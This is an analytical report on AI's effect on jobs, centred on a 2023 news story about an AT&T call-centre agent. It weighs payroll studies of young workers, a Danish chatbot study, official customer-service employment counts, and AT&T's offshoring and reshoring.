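Google also sells AI, and its executive James Manyika has offered to bet against anyone who predicts that half of jobs will go within two years. In Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI*, he says some people made that prediction two years ago. That prediction is easier to dispute than Amodei's forecast, which covered only entry-level office jobs and allowed up to five years. Amodei has also proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which he noted was against his own interest. The proposal makes him look more sincere, but he could still be wrong about the labour market. Altman said in Sydney that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology and "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects.

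The Communications Workers of America has its own interest, since it exists to protect its members' jobs and pay. Its members' fears may also strengthen its case for limits on AI in contracts and law. The union is therefore a better source on how the tools work during a call than on how many calls AI will eventually handle.

### Where Goldberg's stories fit

A news story reflects a claim when it reports that someone holds it, amplifies the claim when it gives it more reach or force than the evidence supports, and qualifies it when it adds limits or contrary facts. A story can do more than one of these. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, quotes Suleyman correctly on "most" tasks and adds evidence that AI had so far had little effect on professional services, but the headline amplifies his claim by saying that "all white-collar work" will be automated within 18 months.

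Goldberg left the business desk two months before Amodei gave his warning, so her business reporting cannot have amplified it. Her call-centre story is not an early example of what he predicted either, because he was talking about entry-level jobs and Sherrod was a long-serving agent who still had her job.

The July 2023 story mainly reflects Sherrod's fear that she was training her replacement. It qualifies that fear by including AT&T's statement that it would always need people and by mentioning the mistakes in the transcripts. The story brought a complaint she had made to a group of officials to a national readership. That is normal for a newspaper, and it misleads only if readers take one agent's fear as evidence of how common job loss is.

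The survey of call-centre workers in the story shows that Sherrod was not alone in worrying. Reading the survey as a forecast would amplify her claim, but nothing in other people's accounts of the story suggests that Goldberg presented it as one. The union's newsletter, which trimmed Sherrod's remarks, is a clearer case of amplification.

The August 2024 essay adds more qualifications. It presents the hopeful idea that AI might free people from pointless jobs, but also notes that those jobs provide salaries and first chances. Nine months before Amodei's warning, Goldberg was asking where displaced workers would go, and the economists she quoted, Autor and Simon Johnson, were already worried about the quality of the work that would be left. The essay also repeats the call-centre agents' fear, again attributing it to only some of them.

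## What the employment evidence has shown since

Ylonda Sherrod feared for her own job, but the clearest change in US payroll records since then has been among younger workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the same age group in less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. Because this decline is relative, it can happen while total employment grows.

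### Young workers in exposed jobs

The three economists ranked occupations into five groups by the 2023 exposure scores and counted how many people of each age the same firms employed every month. For the 16% figure, they also compared jobs within each firm, so that a bad year at one company would not distort the result.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) have since extended *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to June 2026 and switched to a simpler measure. Among 22–25-year-olds, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 11% since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while employment in the other three groups has grown by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 jobs rather than 110 for every 100 in November 2022). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The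 older 16% figure comes from a different method and isn't comparable.

Employers seem to have opened the gap by hiring fewer young people. A wave of layoffs would have raised the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs, but that rate fell, and the drop was no smaller in the occupations most exposed to AI than in those least exposed to it. People aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the workforce in the data, so total employment in the sample still grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

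Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, and didn't fall in the same way where people mostly use it for help with tasks. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and overtime, hardly differed between jobs more and less exposed to AI.

In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to the age of 30, so experience may protect people there less than it protects graduates. This matters for call centres because customer service usually requires only a high-school diploma. Even so, someone with Sherrod's 17 years in the job would fall outside the affected group.

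### What else could explain the gap

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic were cutting back at about the same time. Remote work may also make firms less willing to take on beginners, who learn by sitting near colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect.

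| What the comparison adjusts for | Extra fall in employment, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

*Most exposed fifth of occupations against the least exposed, November 2022 to June 2026*

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference to the estimate. This test could miss harm to office work, because its measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods. Over-hiring in technology does not explain much either. The estimate barely changes when the economists leave out computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they leave out technology firms.

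Adjusting for education makes a much bigger difference, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could plausibly account for them. The economists reply that adjusting for education may remove part of the effect they are looking for, since AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. That is a fair point, but it also means that nobody can use these data to separate the effect of AI from that of other things that hurt young graduates, such as the pandemic's disruption of their schooling.

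The pandemic also distorted the starting point. By mid-2020, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had gained about 13 points on the least exposed, compared with 2018–19. It has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came afterwards, and the fall continued after interest rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, list this timing among their reasons for suspecting AI, but say they cannot yet give a definitive answer.

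ADP's customers tend to be large firms, so its records may not represent the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in ADP's records but 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. The American finding is therefore fairly secure for white-collar industries but much less secure for the economy as a whole.

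### Why a Danish study found so little

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on who was using AI, which ADP's records do not show. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including customer support, and linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours up to December of that year. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after the tools arrived.

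The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily chatbot users, and none of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. Work itself did change, with 85% of users putting the time they saved into other tasks. Where employers actively promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks. Some of these involved checking what the AI had written, which is close to the "babysitting" that David Autor predicted in Goldberg's 2024 essay.

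Both studies can be right because they mostly measure different things. The Danish results on earnings cover people who already had jobs, so they leave out graduates who were never hired. The American results count how many young people had jobs. The Danish records also end 18 months earlier, and both the American gap and the abilities of AI systems grew in that time.

They still conflict, though. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment had declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, but that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were not responsible. These workplaces hired as many young people as others did, even when they also paid for the tools and trained staff to use them. If chatbots were replacing beginners, the decline should have been larger there.

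AI could still be the cause if companies that hadn't adopted it were hiring less because they expected to adopt it, or were losing customers to rivals that already had. A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss both effects. The simpler explanation is that something else was holding back young office workers in both countries, at least until the end of 2024. The Danish study is the best reason to doubt that AI accounts for the whole American gap, but it cannot explain why that gap has widened since then.

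### The job market in late 2026

Official figures still show no sign of the mass unemployment that Dario Amodei warned about. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). Employers nevertheless cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier figures for September and October, the same report says.

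The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than usual because the workforce shrank by 1 million over the year, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, so the number in work hardly changed. Economists attribute slow job growth to an ageing population and lower immigration, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to interest rates and inflation. AI need not have played any part, but a national total is unlikely to show an effect on one small age group in certain occupations.

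Many economists worry less about programmers than about back-office staff such as customer-service representatives, bookkeepers and payroll clerks. A *New York Times* article from June 2026, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Forget coders. The real AI threat is in the back office*, gives several reasons. Companies tend to see this work as a cost to cut. Most of the workers are women, and many have no degree. Researchers at GovAI, an AI-policy non-profit, ranked occupations by exposure to AI and by how well their workers could cope with losing a job, taking account of age, education and income. Customer-service agents and secretaries were highly exposed and poorly placed to cope, whereas software engineers were exposed but better placed to recover.

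Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, adds that such jobs are often the middle step of a career. A receptionist may move into customer service for slightly better pay, and from there into human resources or management. Goldberg's essay raised a similar concern about secretaries and paralegals. Molly Kinder, formerly of Brookings, worries that AI could hurt women without degrees the way factory closures hurt men without degrees.

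The article describes this as "a fear, not a forecast", and the payroll records support that description. Experienced workers in exposed jobs, the people with the most to lose in Kinder's comparison, show no gap like the one among beginners. If that changed, they would have less time and money to adjust than a 23-year-old has.

### Customer-service jobs since 2023

The US government counts customer-service representatives in several ways, and every count has fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026) covers full-time employees and uses a survey of households. The Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* uses a survey of employers and gives the count for the spring before Goldberg's story. *Customer Service Representatives salary*, an unofficial copy on bls-wages.pages.dev, gives that survey's count for the next year. The Bureau bases its ten-year projections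 on another set of figures. Wagedex's *Customer Service Representatives*, also unofficial, gives the 2024 figure, and the Bureau's own *Customer Service Representatives* gives the 2025 figure.

| Count | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees | 2,157,000 (2023) | 1,928,000 (2025) | −10.6% |
| Employer survey | 2,858,710 (May 2023) | 2,725,930 (May 2024) | −4.6% |
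| Starting point for projections | 2,814,000 (2024) | 2,666,000 (2025) | −5.3% |

*Customer-service representatives in the United States. The rows use different methods, so only figures in the same row are comparable.*

The Bureau previously projected that the occupation would shrink by 5.5% between 2024 and 2034. If the two starting points are comparable, nearly all of that decline happened in the first year. The Bureau now expects a further 5% decline by 2035, which it attributes to automation, including self-service systems and phone apps as well as newer technology. It still expects about 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave.

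The fall may instead have happened because employers hired too many people after the pandemic. The full-time figures rose by 16% between 2021 and 2023 before falling back, and in 2025 they were still 3.5% higher than in 2021. Almost the whole fall came in 2024, with a loss of only 8,000 in 2025, when AI tools were better and more common. That timing is hard to explain by AI, though yearly survey figures can fluctuate.

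AT&T was also moving call-centre jobs abroad long before chatbots could answer calls. The union said the company had shifted some 12,000 jobs to overseas call centres since 2011, as Pressman (2017) reported in *Fortune*. A union report the following year put call-centre job cuts at more than 16,000 in seven years, according to Channel Futures' *AT&T Quickly Responds to Scathing CWA Report*. These are the union's figures, and they probably overlap, but they show that AI isn't needed to explain a fall in AT&T's American call-centre jobs. In an undated campaign against further AT&T closures, CWA again had the support of a member of Congress who wanted a law against sending call-centre jobs abroad.

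### The call-centre story, claim by claim

The July 2023 story contained four explicit or implicit claims that later evidence can test. They came from different people, and Goldberg did not forecast layoffs herself.

| Claim | Where it came from | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI hits customer service early | Implied by the choice of subject | Supported for hiring of young workers, but AI's share is undecided |
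| AI leads to layoffs within two years | Call-centre workers in a survey | Undecided |
| The tools make errors | Experience of the Mississippi staff | Supported for 2023, undecided since |
| AT&T will still need people | AT&T | Supported so far |

Customer service was an early case of falling employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that employment of young workers had fallen substantially there and in software development, and the official counts of customer service workers of all ages have dropped too. It is still unclear how much of this is due to AI. The post-pandemic surge and offshoring could each account for part of the fall in the official counts, and the Danish researchers found no significant effect of chatbots in customer support up to the end of 2024.

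The workers expected layoffs by about mid-2025. There were fewer representatives by then, but these counts measure jobs, not dismissals, and high turnover lets call centres shrink without dismissing anyone. Gartner's survey of customer-service leaders covers layoffs more directly, but it dates from spring 2026 and combines planned layoffs with actual ones.

Some evidence covers job losses at AT&T itself, though not in its call centres. According to CWA's *The Union Difference in Telecom Builds on Past Fights Over Workplace Technology*, staff without union representation were three times as likely to lose their jobs as those with it. The non-union group includes software, human-resources and management positions, so the difference may reflect the kind of work as much as the protection of a contract. Still, it suggests that unionised AT&T agents were at less immediate risk of losing their jobs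 than some office staff.

The union's 2026 testimony adds little about the tools' errors. According to CWA, AT&T technician Tony Barlow told the congressional hearing in Georgia that AI tools in call centres now handle note-taking and management work such as scheduling, training and performance reviews. He also said most workers felt the tools had sped up their work and increased monitoring without improving customer service. But those complaints come from the union's 2023 survey, and Barlow repairs lines rather than working in a call centre. Nobody seems to have published a later test of AT&T's transcripts or suggested replies, so the mistakes in the story are good evidence about the tools in 2023 but very weak evidence about how they have performed since.

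AT&T's statement that it would always need people has held up fairly well. In October 2026, the company said it would move customer service for home internet, home phone and postpaid wireless to employees in the United States by the end of 2027 (Keith, 2026, *AT&T to Bring Back Customer Service Jobs to U.S. by 2027*). Many of the new positions will be full-time union jobs, and AT&T plans to rely less on contractors. The move covers a large part of its business, which had 91 million postpaid wireless subscribers at the end of 2025. In May 2026, AT&T's careers page still presented call-centre work as a way to start a career without a degree.

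The plan does not show that AI has failed to replace agents, because AT&T has good reasons to bring jobs home whatever its software can do. In 2026 the FCC, the federal telecoms regulator, asked for comments on limiting the share of calls that companies may send to foreign call centres, and AT&T needs FCC licences to run its wireless network. The company's total headcount does not settle the matter either. AT&T's *Form 10-K* (2026) puts it at about 133,030 at the end of 2025, but the company was hiring thousands of fibre technicians, and those hires could hide a fall in other jobs.

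Bringing work back to the United States could even hide automation. Suppose AT&T closed a foreign call centre with 1,000 agents and hired only 700 people in the United States because software now handled the simple calls. American employment would rise by 700, while the number of people answering AT&T's calls would fall by 300. The union would have reason to welcome the new jobs, and official counts of American jobs would show only the gain.
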